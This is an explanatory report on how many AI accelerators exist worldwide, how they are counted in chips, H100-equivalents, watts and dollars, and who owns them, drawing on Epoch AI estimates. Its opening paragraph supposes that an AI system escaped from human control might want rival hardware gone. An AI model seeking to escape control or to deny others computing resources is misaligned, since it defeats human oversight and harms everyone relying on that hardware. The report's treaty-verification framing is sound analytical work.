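# The world's stock of AI chips: how many exist, where they are, and whether all of them could be found and removed

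## What AI accelerators are and how their number is measured

AI accelerators, also called AI chips, are the specialised processors that train and run large AI models. Every frontier AI product depends on them, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI, and a single company, TSMC of Taiwan, fabricates nearly all of the most advanced ones. This dependence raises the question of whether a government, a group of states acting together, or an AI system that had escaped human control could deny everyone else the hardware for advanced AI. The question concerns people who study AI risk, because such a system might have reason to want rival hardware gone, and people who study AI treaties, because limiting AI development through chips depends on inspectors being able to find them. Governments already use hardware to control AI development on a smaller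 scale. The United States has broadly restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and several governments impose requirements on models whose training took more than a set amount of computation.

### What counts as an accelerator

A neural network is mostly large tables of numbers, and running one means multiplying those tables together. Each multiplication is simple, and most can happen at the same time because they do not depend on each other's results. The central processor of an ordinary computer has a modest number of cores that are good at long, varied sequences of instructions. An accelerator has thousands of simple arithmetic units that all do the same kind of calculation at once. Those units sit idle unless numbers reach them quickly, so most designers put high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is fast and expensive, in the same package as the processor. The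 largest models do not fit in one chip's memory, so data-center accelerators also have fast links that let many of them work as one machine.

Nvidia calls its accelerators GPUs (graphics processing units) because they descend from graphics chips. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips do the same work but are more specialized. Google and Amazon developed them mainly for their own data centers, where they use the chips themselves and rent them to customers, though Google has recently begun to sell TPUs outright. Gaming cards also descend from those graphics chips, and some AI practitioners use them, but they have less memory and lack fast links between chips, so they are poorly suited to large clusters. A phone chip usually has a small block for neural-network arithmetic, enough to run a small model on a few watts.

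Which chips to count is partly a matter of convention. Epoch AI's open database, *AI Chip Sales*, covers accelerators designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) excludes gaming GPUs and Nvidia's chips for self-driving cars. It also sets sales of Nvidia's L40, a lower-grade data-center GPU, at zero because so little information is available. One analyst had forecast L40 sales of $2 to 3 billion for 2023, perhaps a tenth of what buyers spent on Nvidia's flagship H100 that year. Epoch AI says it also does not track Intel's Gaudi, Microsoft's Maia, Meta's MTIA, Tesla's Dojo or the products of the specialist firms Groq and Cerebras.

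These gaps are tolerable in an estimate of world capacity, since the five designers account for the large majority of it. They are a bigger problem for finding every chip, because collecting everything the database covers would still leave all of this other hardware in place.

### Chips, H100-equivalents, watts and dollars

The obvious unit is the chip, which suits anyone who has to collect the hardware piece by piece. By Epoch AI's count, the five designers had shipped roughly 20 million chips by late 2025. Chip counts can differ, however, depending on what is counted as one chip. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in late 2025 that the company had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs. You and colleagues point out that he was counting each of the two silicon dies inside every package, and that the number was 3 million by the usual method of counting packages.

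A bigger drawback is that one chip may do many times the work of another. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, shipments of TPUs rose by about 65%, to roughly 800,000, while their combined computing power doubled, because production moved to stronger models. Analysts therefore convert chips into H100-equivalents (H100e), taking as their yardstick the H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024:

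H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak dense 8-bit rate ÷ the H100's peak dense 8-bit rate)

"8-bit" means that each number is stored in eight binary digits, which is coarse but precise enough for most work running trained models and for training at the major labs. "Dense" means that the rate excludes the gain some chips get from skipping zeros, which doubles their advertised speed. The H100 peaks at about 1,979 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second and Google's TPUv7 at about 4,600 trillion, or 2.3 times as many. One million TPUv7 chips therefore count as 2.3 million H100 equivalents (H100e). The total for a mixed stock is the sum of the H100e for each type of chip.

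Some older chips have no 8-bit arithmetic, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* converts them using their 16-bit rate. Huawei has published no 8-bit figure for its Ascend 910C, so You and colleagues assume its 8-bit rate is about twice its 16-bit rate.

The stock can also be measured in watts, by how much electricity it needs, which matters to anyone trying to locate it. A chip's thermal design power (TDP) is roughly the most power it can draw continuously, which is 700 watts for an H100. Servers, switches and cooling also need power, so a whole facility needs about twice its chips' combined TDP. A million H100s have a combined TDP of 700 megawatts and would need about 1.4 gigawatts to run at full load. Published figures for data centers may cover the chips, all the computing equipment (IT power) or the entire site, and confusing them can easily cause an error of a factor of two.

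Much of the counting starts with company accounts, which are in dollars, but a dollar buys very different amounts of computing depending on who spends it. Nvidia's customers pay a price that includes Nvidia's large margin, while Google and Amazon pay their manufacturing partners closer to cost. The research firm SemiAnalysis, cited in You et al., estimates that Amazon pays about $4,000 for a Trainium2, which has two thirds of the H100's peak rate. An H100 sells for more than $20,000. Totals also depend on which cost is counted. Spending on accelerators in 2025 adds up to about $196 billion in Epoch AI's quarterly series, while a separate Epoch AI estimate, covering four designers, puts the cost of the components at roughly $53 billion. Neither figure includes the data centers.

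Comparisons of chip numbers can differ widely depending on the unit used. In the fourth quarter of 2023, Google received nearly as many TPU v5e chips, a small and cheap model, as Nvidia sold H100s, according to median estimates from the data behind Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*.

| Unit | Google TPU v5e | Nvidia H100 | TPU v5e relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
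| Chips | 388,000 | 422,000 | 92% |
| H100e | 77,000 | 422,000 | 18% |
| Combined TDP | 87 MW | 296 MW | 30% |
| Purchase cost | $1.05 billion | $10.6 billion | 10% |

A claim that somebody holds "half the world's AI chips" is ambiguous unless the unit is specified. Seizing all the H100s in this batch, for example, would remove 52% of the chips and 85% of the computing power.

### Where H100e misleads

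H100e is the ratio of a chip's peak performance to an H100's, as given in their specification sheets. A well-tuned training run typically uses 35 to 50% of a chip's peak, and a poorly tuned one much less. H100e comparisons are less reliable because this fraction differs between chips, depending on memory, the links between chips and software, which the formula leaves out.

Counting chips in H100e leaves out differences in memory. Nvidia's H200 has the same peak rate as the H100 and so counts as one H100e, although it holds 141 gigabytes against the H100's 80. When a model writes text, the chip must reread the model's parameters and a stored record of the conversation for each new token (a word or piece of a word), so memory speed often limits how fast the model can write. *AgentX*, a SemiAnalysis benchmark (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), replayed recorded sessions of AI coding agents on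 more than a thousand chips. A server of Nvidia B300s, which have 50% more memory than B200s, could keep the record of about 43 million tokens in fast memory, against 22 million for a server of B200s. With 384 sessions running at once, the B300 server had 91% of the stored record it needed in fast memory, compared with 73% for the B200 server running 196 sessions.

Software can change the ranking of two chips without any change in the hardware or its value in H100e. Quilici and colleagues found that, when running the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, AMD's MI355X matched the B200 in performance per dollar until 21 August 2026. The B200 then moved ahead because programmers improved vLLM, an open-source program for serving models.

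Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, introduced in November 2026 in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026), compares chips by how much inference (the running of trained models) they can deliver. It takes into account memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. Its results differ greatly from the H100e ratios. According to figures in *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026), a summary of the index, Nvidia's GB300 has 2.5 times the H100's peak 8-bit rate but about 25 times its capacity for running AI agents. The links between GPUs explain part of this difference. GB300s in racks that link 72 GPUs have about 1.9 times the capacity per GPU of B300s in groups of eight, though both use the same generation of silicon.

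The tenfold gap matters for judging what an incomplete seizure would leave behind. If 100,000 H100s escaped, they would equal 40,000 GB300s when measured in H100e, but only 4,000 on the index. Old chips are the most likely to have changed owners several times, and if the index is right, H100e would greatly overstate how well a remnant of them could run agents.

The figure of 25 is uncertain because it comes from a model of agentic work rather than from timed runs. The AgentX measurements also show a large advantage for the B300. Quilici and colleagues report that on Alibaba's Qwen3.5 model, the B300, using 4-bit numbers, gave 12 times the H100's performance per dollar. Because a B300 costs more than an H100, the gap per chip must be wider still. But the index covers only inference. Training large models keeps the arithmetic units busier, so the H100e ratio is probably more accurate for training.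 The choice of measure also affects how fast the world's capacity appears to grow. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that capacity for agentic inference had grown 4.6-fold while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold.

No other single specification would do better. Memory bandwidth, for example, fails as a measure for chips with an unusual layout. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of Groq's processor, which keeps its memory on the chip. Its HBM bandwidth is therefore zero, yet it moves data at 150 terabytes per second, many times faster than a B200.

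Direct measurement is also difficult, because the result depends on how the operator runs the machine. Nexithon Technologies quotes a November 2026 test of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin system. With 1,536 simultaneous requests, the system produced 48,929 tokens per second in total, or about 32 for each user. With five requests, the total was 804, but each user got 161. In another test, the storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius got 3.7 times as much output from the same eight GPUs by adding a shared tier of flash storage, a gain that a chip count would not show. WEKA sells such storage, so the figure may overstate the benefit.

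Analysts still use H100e because they can calculate it from only a chip count and a published specification, and because it does not change with each software update. It is a fair measure of a stock's size but a poor way to compare old chips with new ones.

### Sold, installed and running

A chip passes through several stages before it is used, and different counts include it at different stages. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom (which supplies Google's TPUs) record revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, which Epoch AI notes may be a firm that assembles servers rather than the one that will use them. Assembly and onward delivery take time, and installation takes weeks or months more. Counts based on revenue therefore include chips that have not yet been installed, but exclude the chip companies' unsold inventory.

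Amazon said, for example, that a million Trainium2 chips would be online at its data center in New Carlisle, Indiana, by the end of 2025. On 7 January 2026, You and colleagues wrote that they could not confirm that all of the chips were operating, but thought it very likely that Amazon had already acquired them. An inventory of delivered hardware should include all one million, but an estimate of working capacity on that date might not. A search based on heat or electricity use would also miss any chips still in storage, because they give off no heat and draw no power.

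Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips, which creates an error in the opposite direction by making its count too high. It reasons that hardware lasts several years and that recent sales are much larger than older ones. Leaving retired chips in the count barely affects the total in H100e, but it affects the number of physical chips more, because the oldest chips make up a larger share of units than of computing power.

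### Owner, user and host country

A chip can be attributed to its owner, to the user who runs work on it, or to the country with legal power over the building that houses it. Epoch AI attributes chips to their owner, so the chips that OpenAI rents from Microsoft count as Microsoft's. At the end of 2025, Anthropic likewise owned very little of the hardware it trained on and relied mainly on Amazon and Google.

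A chip's owner, user and host country can all differ. Suppose a Chinese company rents accelerators from an American cloud provider whose data center is in Malaysia. A table of owners would list these chips under the United States, although a Chinese company decides what runs on them. Washington could order the provider to cut off the customer, but removing the machines would require Malaysia's consent. There can also be more companies between the owner and the user. Microsoft, for example, rents some of its capacity from smaller cloud companies and then rents it out to its own customers.

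## Estimating the world total from sales

Nobody publishes a count of the world's AI accelerators. Most of the companies that design them do not disclose how many they sell, and Nvidia does so only occasionally. But listed companies have to report their revenue every quarter, and analysts know roughly what the main chips cost, so dividing revenue by price gives an estimate of how many were sold. Epoch AI builds its AI Chip Sales dataset this way where it can, and uses other evidence where a designer's accounts contain too little detail.

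### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

The estimate by You and colleagues starts from Nvidia's "compute revenue", which is its data-center revenue without networking equipment. It came to $111.0 billion for the nine months to October 2025. They assume that 95 to 99% of this is hardware and the rest software and cloud services. They then split the revenue among chip models. Nvidia gives no regular breakdown, but its executives often comment on the mix when they present quarterly results, saying for example that the Blackwell generation had reached nearly 70% of data-center compute revenue in the quarter to April 2025. Dividing each model's revenue by its average price gives the number of chips, which Epoch AI converts to H100e.

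The table shows the calculation for the third quarter of 2025, using median estimates from Epoch AI. The revenue column is the number of chips multiplied by their price. The H20 is a chip that Nvidia weakened to comply with American export rules on China.

| Chip | Revenue | Average price | Chips | H100e per chip | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | $23.3 billion | $43,000 | 541,100 | 2.53 | 1,367,000 |
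| B200 | $12.8 billion | $37,000 | 347,000 | 2.53 | 876,800 |
| H100 and H200 | $3.2 billion | $25,000 | 126,800 | 1.00 | 126,800 |
| H20 | $0.2 billion | $12,000 | 17,200 | 0.15 | 2,600 |
| Total | $39.5 billion | | 1,032,100 | | 2,373,200 |

The $39.5 billion figure is plausible for one quarter of a nine-month period in which sales were rising and totaled $111.0 billion. It cannot exactly match any figure in Nvidia's accounts, because Nvidia's fiscal quarters end about a month after calendar quarters. Epoch AI converts between the two by assuming that sales were spread evenly across each fiscal quarter.

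Epoch AI does not know the inputs exactly, so it gives each one a range, such as $38,000 to $49,000 for the price of a B300. A program picks a random value from each range, calculates the number of chips, and repeats this many times, which is called Monte Carlo simulation. The median result is the estimate, and the 5th and 95th percentiles are the ends of a 90% interval. For the B300 in this quarter, the interval is 461,000 to 638,000 chips. The price range alone would give 475,000 to 612,000, and the extra width comes from other inputs, such as the B300's share of revenue.

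The result can be checked against Nvidia's own statements. Jensen Huang said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and, by the usual method of counting, 3 million Blackwells (mainly the B200 and B300) outside China by October 2025. You and colleagues estimate 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. Their Blackwell figure is about 15% too low, which puts the true number near the upper end of the usual 90% interval for these chips. Correcting both figures would raise the world total at that date by about 5%.

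The close match for Hopper is weaker evidence than it seems. In January 2026, You and colleagues fixed an error in their code, which raised their Hopper count above Huang's figure. They then raised their price assumptions slightly, which brought the count almost back to its earlier level. Huang's statement is therefore partly an input to the estimate, and only the Blackwell comparison is an independent test.

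### Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon

Google does not disclose how many TPUs it buys, so You et al. estimate its purchases from the accounts of its supplier, Broadcom, which turns Google's designs into finished chips and orders them from TSMC. Broadcom had almost exactly $20 billion of AI semiconductor revenue in its 2025 fiscal year. About 65% of it, or $13 billion, came from custom accelerators, and Google probably paid about $12 billion of that.

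The price of a TPU is harder to estimate because it has had only one buyer. You et al. add up the cost of the silicon, memory, packaging and other parts, then allow for Broadcom's gross margin, which they put at 50 to 65% of the price. At a margin of 60%, a chip that costs Broadcom $1,000 to make would sell for $2,500. For the TPUv7, they estimate a production cost of $4,600 to $5,500 and a price of about $12,000. Other analysts estimate the price at $8,000 to $13,000.

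The mix of models matters more than the price. When You and colleagues revised their assumptions about the mix and Broadcom's margins in January 2026, their estimate of the number of TPUs rose by 5%, but their estimate of the TPUs' total computing power rose by 36%. The uncertainty is greatest when a new model comes out. For the TPUv7 in the third quarter of 2025, the 90% interval runs from 24,000 to 78,000 chips, so the top is more than three times the bottom, compared with 1.4 times for the B300.

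AMD reports a single revenue figure for data-center products, which combines its Instinct accelerators with ordinary server processors. AMD disclosed that Instinct revenue exceeded $5 billion in 2024, but for later quarters You et al. have to estimate the split. They attribute roughly $1.5 to $2.4 billion of the $4.34 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to Instinct, then apply the same method as for Nvidia. Prices vary a lot between customers. Microsoft reportedly pays about $10,000 for an MI300X, while other reports put the price as high as $15,000.

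You and colleagues have no revenue model for Huawei and instead combine other analysts' estimates, which disagree. For 2025, SemiAnalysis projected 653,000 of the Ascend 910C, Bernstein 350,000 and Bloomberg about 300,000. The US Commerce Department put the total for all Ascend chips at just 200,000, possibly because it counted only chips made entirely within China. You and colleagues follow SemiAnalysis, whose work is the most detailed, and settle on about 600,000 of the 910C and 200,000 of the older 910B. They convert these to 530,000 H100e, with an interval of 450,000 to 620,000. That interval is too narrow, because Bernstein's figures of 350,000 for each chip would come to about 390,000 H100e, well below its lower end. The dataset includes a note that Huawei's intervals should not be taken too literally.

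Amazon makes Trainium chips for its own data centers, so it has no chip sales to divide by a price. Instead, You and colleagues start from two campuses that Amazon built for Anthropic, in Indiana and Mississippi, which together had about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips in January 2026. They judge that this was about half of all Trainium2 chips, so they estimate a total of 2.5 million, with a plausible range of 2 to 3 million.

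The evidence that the two campuses held half of the chips is indirect. Amazon's revenue from renting out Trainium2 grew 150% in the third quarter of 2025, soon after the campuses began to come online, which suggests that they held more than half of the chips Amazon rents out. Amazon also keeps some chips for its own services, which lowers the campuses' share of the total. Early in 2025, Morgan Stanley estimated from Amazon's allocation of packaging capacity that TSMC would make 1.1 to 1.4 million Trainium2 chips that year. You and colleagues think this was too low, but it makes a total of 4 million or more unlikely. The 1.3 million chips at the two campuses are a solid minimum, but the rest of the estimate depends solely on the campuses' share of the total. If that share were 40%, for example, the total would be 3.25 million.

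Epoch AI has the most confidence in its Nvidia figures and the least in its figures for Amazon's Trainium chips. Unlike Amazon, Nvidia reports the relevant revenue, has its prices followed by many journalists and analysts, and has twice given a number that outsiders could compare with their own estimates.

### How many chips there are

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million H100e. The quarterly estimates in the dataset's end-of-January edition, which included the upward revision for TPUs, total 18.1 million H100e, or 20.7 million chips.

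| Designer | Chips (millions) | H100e (millions) | Share of chips | Share of H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 9.5 | 11.4 | 46% | 63% |
| Google | 5.7 | 3.1 | 27% | 17% |
| Amazon | 3.5 | 1.9 | 17% | 10% |
| AMD | 0.8 | 1.0 | 4% | 6% |
| Huawei | 1.25 | 0.7 | 6% | 4% |
| Total | 20.7 | 18.1 | | |

These sums stop before the end of 2025, around the end of October for Nvidia and Google and at the end of September for AMD. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, a graphic that uses the same unit, covers the whole fourth quarter: 2.96 million H100e for Nvidia, 976,000 for Google, 226,000 for AMD, 221,000 for Amazon and 132,000 for Huawei, or 4.5 million in total. Replacing the incomplete quarter with these figures brings the total at the end of 2025 to about 21 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives a round 20 million for the same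 date. The January edition of Epoch AI's data had put Amazon's fourth quarter at 388,000, so if Voronoi used a later edition of the same data, Epoch AI had cut its Trainium estimate by more than 40%.

Two methods of extending the total to mid-2026 both give about 33 million H100e. The first takes the quarterly estimates, which add up to 12.6 million by the end of June 2025, and applies the 2.6-fold growth that Li found for the following year. The second starts from 20 million at the end of 2025 and assumes that quarterly additions, which were 4.5 million in the fourth quarter, keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the trend since 2024. That adds 5.7 million in the first quarter of 2026 and 7.1 million in the second.

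The estimate for December 2026 is less certain. The stock at the beginning of that month would have been about 45 million H100e if sales had stayed at 7.1 million H100e a quarter after June, or close to 50 million if sales had followed the trend.

The number of physical chips has grown more slowly. Blackwells and the TPUs that Broadcom shipped in mid-2026 each count for about 2.5 H100e, while a Trainium2 or an Ascend 910C counts for less than one. If new chips average 2 to 2.5 H100e each, the world had roughly 27 million chips in mid-2026 and probably more than 30 million by December.

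### How fast the stock grows and how old it is

Epoch AI has published several growth rates that look inconsistent, mainly because they measure different things over different periods.

| Growth | What grew | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold a year | H100e sold per quarter | 2022 to late 2025 |
| 2.5-fold a year | H100e sold per quarter | Since 2024 |
| 2.6-fold | All H100e sold to date | Year to mid-2026 |
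| Twofold in one quarter | H100e of TPUs shipped | Broadcom's second to third fiscal quarters of 2026 |

Epoch AI presented the first figure (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1) as the growth of total capacity, but calculated it by fitting a trend to quarterly sales. The 2.5-fold rate that Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in November also describes quarterly sales. The main difference is that the first figure, which is older, includes 2023, when sales grew about sixfold as companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT.

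If sales grew at a steady rate, the total stock would eventually grow at that rate too. But sales jumped in 2023, which left the stock from earlier years unusually small compared with what came after, so for a while the total grew faster than sales. It grew about 3.5-fold in the year to mid-2025, according to the quarterly estimates. The next year it grew 2.6-fold, which is close to the growth rate of sales, as expected once the effect of 2023 had faded.

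Growth may have slowed further in 2026. Bogaart and colleagues mention some evidence of this but say it is not statistically significant. Any slowdown could be a lull between two generations of chips. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* lists a doubling of TPU shipments to 2 million H100e, but this covers one supplier in one quarter, which ended on 2 August. Before that, shipments had barely grown for about half a year, from 976,000 in late 2025 to about 1 million in the previous quarter. Measured from the middle of the fourth quarter of 2025 to the middle of Broadcom's third fiscal quarter, shipments doubled in about seven months, or roughly 3.4-fold growth a year. Google's chips were therefore gaining on the rest of the industry, but far more slowly than a doubling every quarter would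 suggest.

The growth rate also shows how old the stock is. If total computing power has grown 2.6-fold in a year, last year's stock is 1/2.6, or 38%, of today's, and the other 62% must be less than a year old. New chips make up a smaller share of the number of chips, because recent chips are much more powerful. About 16.6 million of the roughly 27 million chips in mid-2026 were already in the count a year earlier.

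| Age in mid-2026 | Share of H100e | Share of chips (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 62% | 39% |
| 1 to 2 years | 27% | 36% |
| Over 2 years | 11% | 25% |

Someone who found every chip from the latest year would have located most of the world's computing power but well under half of its accelerators.

### Checking the total against components and power

Every accelerator needs parts that few companies make, and the supply of those parts limits how many chips can exist. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes checking the sales estimates by multiplying the estimated number of chips by the parts in each one and comparing the result with what the suppliers could have produced.

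High-bandwidth memory gives the tightest limit. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron are the main suppliers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) found that the chips of Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD used nearly all of the world's supply in the second half of 2025. If these companies had shipped 50% more chips than Epoch AI estimates, with the same mix of models, they would have needed about 50% more memory than existed. An overestimate is harder to rule out, because buyers may have stockpiled memory and the supply figures are also estimates.

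Advanced packaging sets a similar limit. Most leading accelerators depend on a TSMC process called CoWoS, which places the processor and its memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. The four companies took nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output in late 2024 and early 2025, and about 80 to 85% after TSMC expanded, which left 15 to 20% for all other customers. An unknown producer could not have made accelerators of this type in numbers comparable to Nvidia's without showing up in these figures.

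The processor wafers are a much weaker check, because the four companies used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge capacity in 2024 and 2025. Even twice as many chips would have fitted easily. AI accounts for a larger share of TSMC's revenue, around a third according to *AI Chips Drive Around A Third Of TSMC Revenues* (Morgan, 2026).

These checks are of little use for estimating how many chips Huawei has made. Samsung alone sent an estimated 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory to Chinese customers in December 2024, just before American export controls stopped such sales, and nobody outside China knows how quickly those customers have used the stacks. Memory supply also can't be used to count chips such as Groq's, which do not use high-bandwidth memory.

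Epoch AI calculated that all the chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts at full load, roughly the peak demand of New York State. It got this figure by multiplying the chips' rated power, about 12 gigawatts, by 2.5 to cover the whole facility. The figure is therefore not an independent check on the chip count, because any error in the count changes it by the same proportion. The factor of 2.5 is also uncertain. It comes from a data center with Nvidia's GB200 racks, and Epoch AI's other rule of thumb, a factor of two, gives a total of 24 gigawatts.

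A real test requires an independent power figure. OpenAI has disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of data-center capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.7 million H100e. Dividing the $16 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing that year by plausible rental prices gives a broadly similar number. At OpenAI's ratio of computing power to electricity, 20 million H100e would need about 22 gigawatts. Older chips use more power for the same work, so a world total of 24 to 30 gigawatts is reasonable. The comparison would reveal a twofold error in the world total only if many more companies made similar disclosures.

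### Stored, missing and retired chips

Sales figures leave out unsold inventory, which can be large. Nvidia had about $21 billion of it at the end of 2025. Companies value inventory at what it cost them, and You and colleagues estimate that a B200 costs only about $6,400 to make. At that cost, $21 billion would be 3.3 million B200s, or 8 million H100e, compared with about 570,000 B200s at the $37,000 that customers pay. The true number must be much lower than 3.3 million, since inventory also includes raw materials, unfinished products and networking equipment. Even so, anyone trying to collect every chip would have to search the warehouses of Nvidia and its suppliers as well as data centers.

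How much of the delivered stock is running depends on the delay between sale and installation. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were in operation if the whole delay, including server assembly, is one quarter, but only about 12 million if it is two quarters.

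The delay may have grown since then. In September, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told analysts that his company could ship significantly more chips but wondered whether customers could deploy them on time (Millward 2026, *Broadcom Q3 Results*). That month, the technology critic Ed Zitron claimed that more than $200 billion worth of GPUs were sitting uninstalled in warehouses (Zitron 2026, *Where're All The AI Chips?*). At $40,000 each, that would be 5 million Blackwells, or nearly 13 million H100e. All five designers together sold about that much in the first half of 2026, so the claim implies an average delay of around two quarters, which is at the long end of Epoch AI's range but not absurd. If Zitron is right, the number of chips in the world stays the same, but more than a third of the mid-2026 computing power would have been switched off.

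Besides omitting the makers that Epoch AI does not track, the dataset has no figures for AMD, Amazon and Huawei before 2024. Epoch AI justifies this by saying that the three accounted for less than 10% of production in early 2024, but in its own table they account for about 25% of the H100e sold in the first quarter of that year. If they had the same share in 2022 and 2023, the dataset is missing about 500,000 H100e from those years, which is less than 2% of the mid-2026 total. The world total already includes smuggled chips, because the designer records the original sale.

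How far retired chips inflate the count depends on how long accelerators last. You et al. put the typical life of an accelerator at three to six years. Epoch AI acknowledges that the exact figure is controversial, but thinks many chips from 2023 and earlier are still in service. Rental prices support this view, since they rose by about 30% per GPU-hour in the first months of 2026, giving owners a reason to keep old hardware running.

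The error is small even if chips have a short lifetime. If every chip lasted exactly three years, those sold before July 2023 would be gone by mid-2026. They make up about 1.65 million of the chips in the dataset, or 6% of the total, but only 2% of the computing power. The error will grow over the next two years as the roughly 2.7 million H100s that Nvidia sold in 2024 reach the same age. Companies may also retire working chips because newer ones are cheaper to run, and then sell them, so a retired chip has not necessarily left the world's stock.

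## Working out who owns the chips

Sales figures show how many chips exist but not who has them, because chip companies rarely name their customers. Epoch AI therefore built a second dataset, AI Chip Owners, which divides the sales total among companies using the methods described in its *Methodology*. Google and Amazon kept the chips they designed through the end of 2025, so the dataset assigns all TPUs to Google and all Trainium chips to Amazon. It assigns Huawei's chips to Chinese companies as a group. For AMD, Epoch AI relies mainly on the research firm Omdia, which estimated that Meta bought about half the units of AMD's main accelerator in 2024 and Microsoft about 30%. Nvidia's chips, which provide nearly two thirds of the world's computing power, are harder to assign because Nvidia sells to many companies.

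### Dividing Nvidia's sales

Nvidia often tells investors what share of its data-center revenue comes from its largest customers. It put the share from cloud providers at about 45% for the quarter to July 2024 and about 50% for three quarters between then and July 2025. Epoch AI takes "cloud providers" to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. The figures left out Meta, which did not rent out chips. For the quarter to January 2026, Nvidia gave a figure of slightly over 50% for its top five customers, including Meta. The earlier figures would have been about 60% with Meta included, so the combined share of these large customers had fallen.

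Many customers buy Nvidia's chips through companies that assemble servers. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia's percentages include these indirect purchases, because hyperscalers' direct orders alone could hardly account for half of Nvidia's revenue.

Financial analysts have estimated how much each company buys. Bloomberg's analysts put Microsoft at 19% of Nvidia's total revenue in January 2025, Meta at 9.3%, Amazon at 7.5% and Google at 5.6%. Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 of Nvidia's AI chips in 2024, about twice as many as Meta, which came second with 224,000. Epoch AI combined these estimates and divided the revenue shares by 0.88, because data-center products brought in about 88% of Nvidia's revenue that year. This converts Microsoft's 19% of all revenue to roughly 21% of data-center revenue.

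Meta's own plans provide a partial check on the analysts' figures. In January 2024, it said it would buy 340,000 Hopper chips that year, about 12.5% of the 2.7 million that Epoch AI thinks Nvidia sold. This is close to the 11% that the analysts' figures imply, but Meta never confirmed that it carried out the plan.

Most of these estimates date from 2024 or early 2025, and Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024. Epoch AI updated them using capital expenditure, the money companies report spending on buildings and equipment. If Meta's share of Nvidia's revenue had stayed at 11%, Nvidia chips would have made up a smaller part of Meta's capital spending in 2025 than in 2024. That seems wrong when AI was driving the spending up, so Epoch AI raised Meta's share to 13%. Oracle spent about half as much as Meta, but it leases its buildings and spends mostly on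 computing equipment, so Epoch AI gave it more than half of Meta's share.

This method works less well for Google and Amazon. Both spend heavily on their own chips, and some of Amazon's spending goes to warehouses.

| Company | Share of Nvidia's data-center revenue, 2024 | Share in most of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 11% | 13% |
| Amazon | 8% | 9% |
| Google | 8% | 9% |
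| Oracle | about 5% | 7–8% |
| Total | about 53% | about 60% |

For the quarter to January 2026, Epoch AI scaled all five shares down until they added up to 53%, to match Nvidia's statement.

Press reports about single orders can be unreliable. In 2025, for example, the Financial Times reported that Oracle planned to spend $40 billion on 400,000 GB200s for a data center in Abilene, Texas. That is $100,000 per chip, but even a complete rack costs less than $50,000 per chip. Epoch AI suggests that the sum may have included a later expansion or equipment other than computers.

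A share of revenue is not quite a share of chips, because large customers pay less. SemiAnalysis reports that hyperscalers pay 5 to 10% less for Nvidia servers than neoclouds do. Let d be this discount and h the hyperscalers' share of the market. If everyone else pays a price P, hyperscalers pay P(1 − d), and the average price is P(1 − hd). The number of chips that a hyperscaler gets for its money, relative to a buyer paying the average price, is therefore:

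(1 − hd) ÷ (1 − d)

With h at 0.5 and d at 0.10, the factor is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06. If the average price of a B200 is $37,000, a hyperscaler would pay about $35,100, so $1 billion would buy 28,500 chips instead of 27,000. At a discount of 5%, the factor is only 1.03. This correction is small compared with the uncertainty about the shares. For example, an error of two percentage points in Google's 9% share would change the estimate of its Nvidia chips by more than a fifth.

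### The five hyperscalers

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. They owned only about 60% of the Nvidia chips, but Google and Amazon also had chips of their own design.

Google was the largest owner, with about 5 million H100e, roughly a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). TPUs made up about 3.7 million of this and Nvidia chips 1.2 million. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives a 90% interval of 4.25 to 5.85 million for Google's total. Meta had about 2.3 million H100e, a fifth of it from AMD chips. These figures omit the chips that Meta and Microsoft design themselves, which Epoch AI says are made in far smaller numbers than Google's and Amazon's.

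After Amazon disclosed its volumes, Epoch AI cut its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from 2.5 million in January to about 1.4 million in March 2026, according to the *Changelog* (2026) for its sales data. The earlier count of 1.3 million chips at Amazon's two campuses for Anthropic was also too high. Epoch AI now estimates that there are about 700,000 in Indiana and the equivalent of 200,000 H100s, or some 300,000 chips, in Mississippi.

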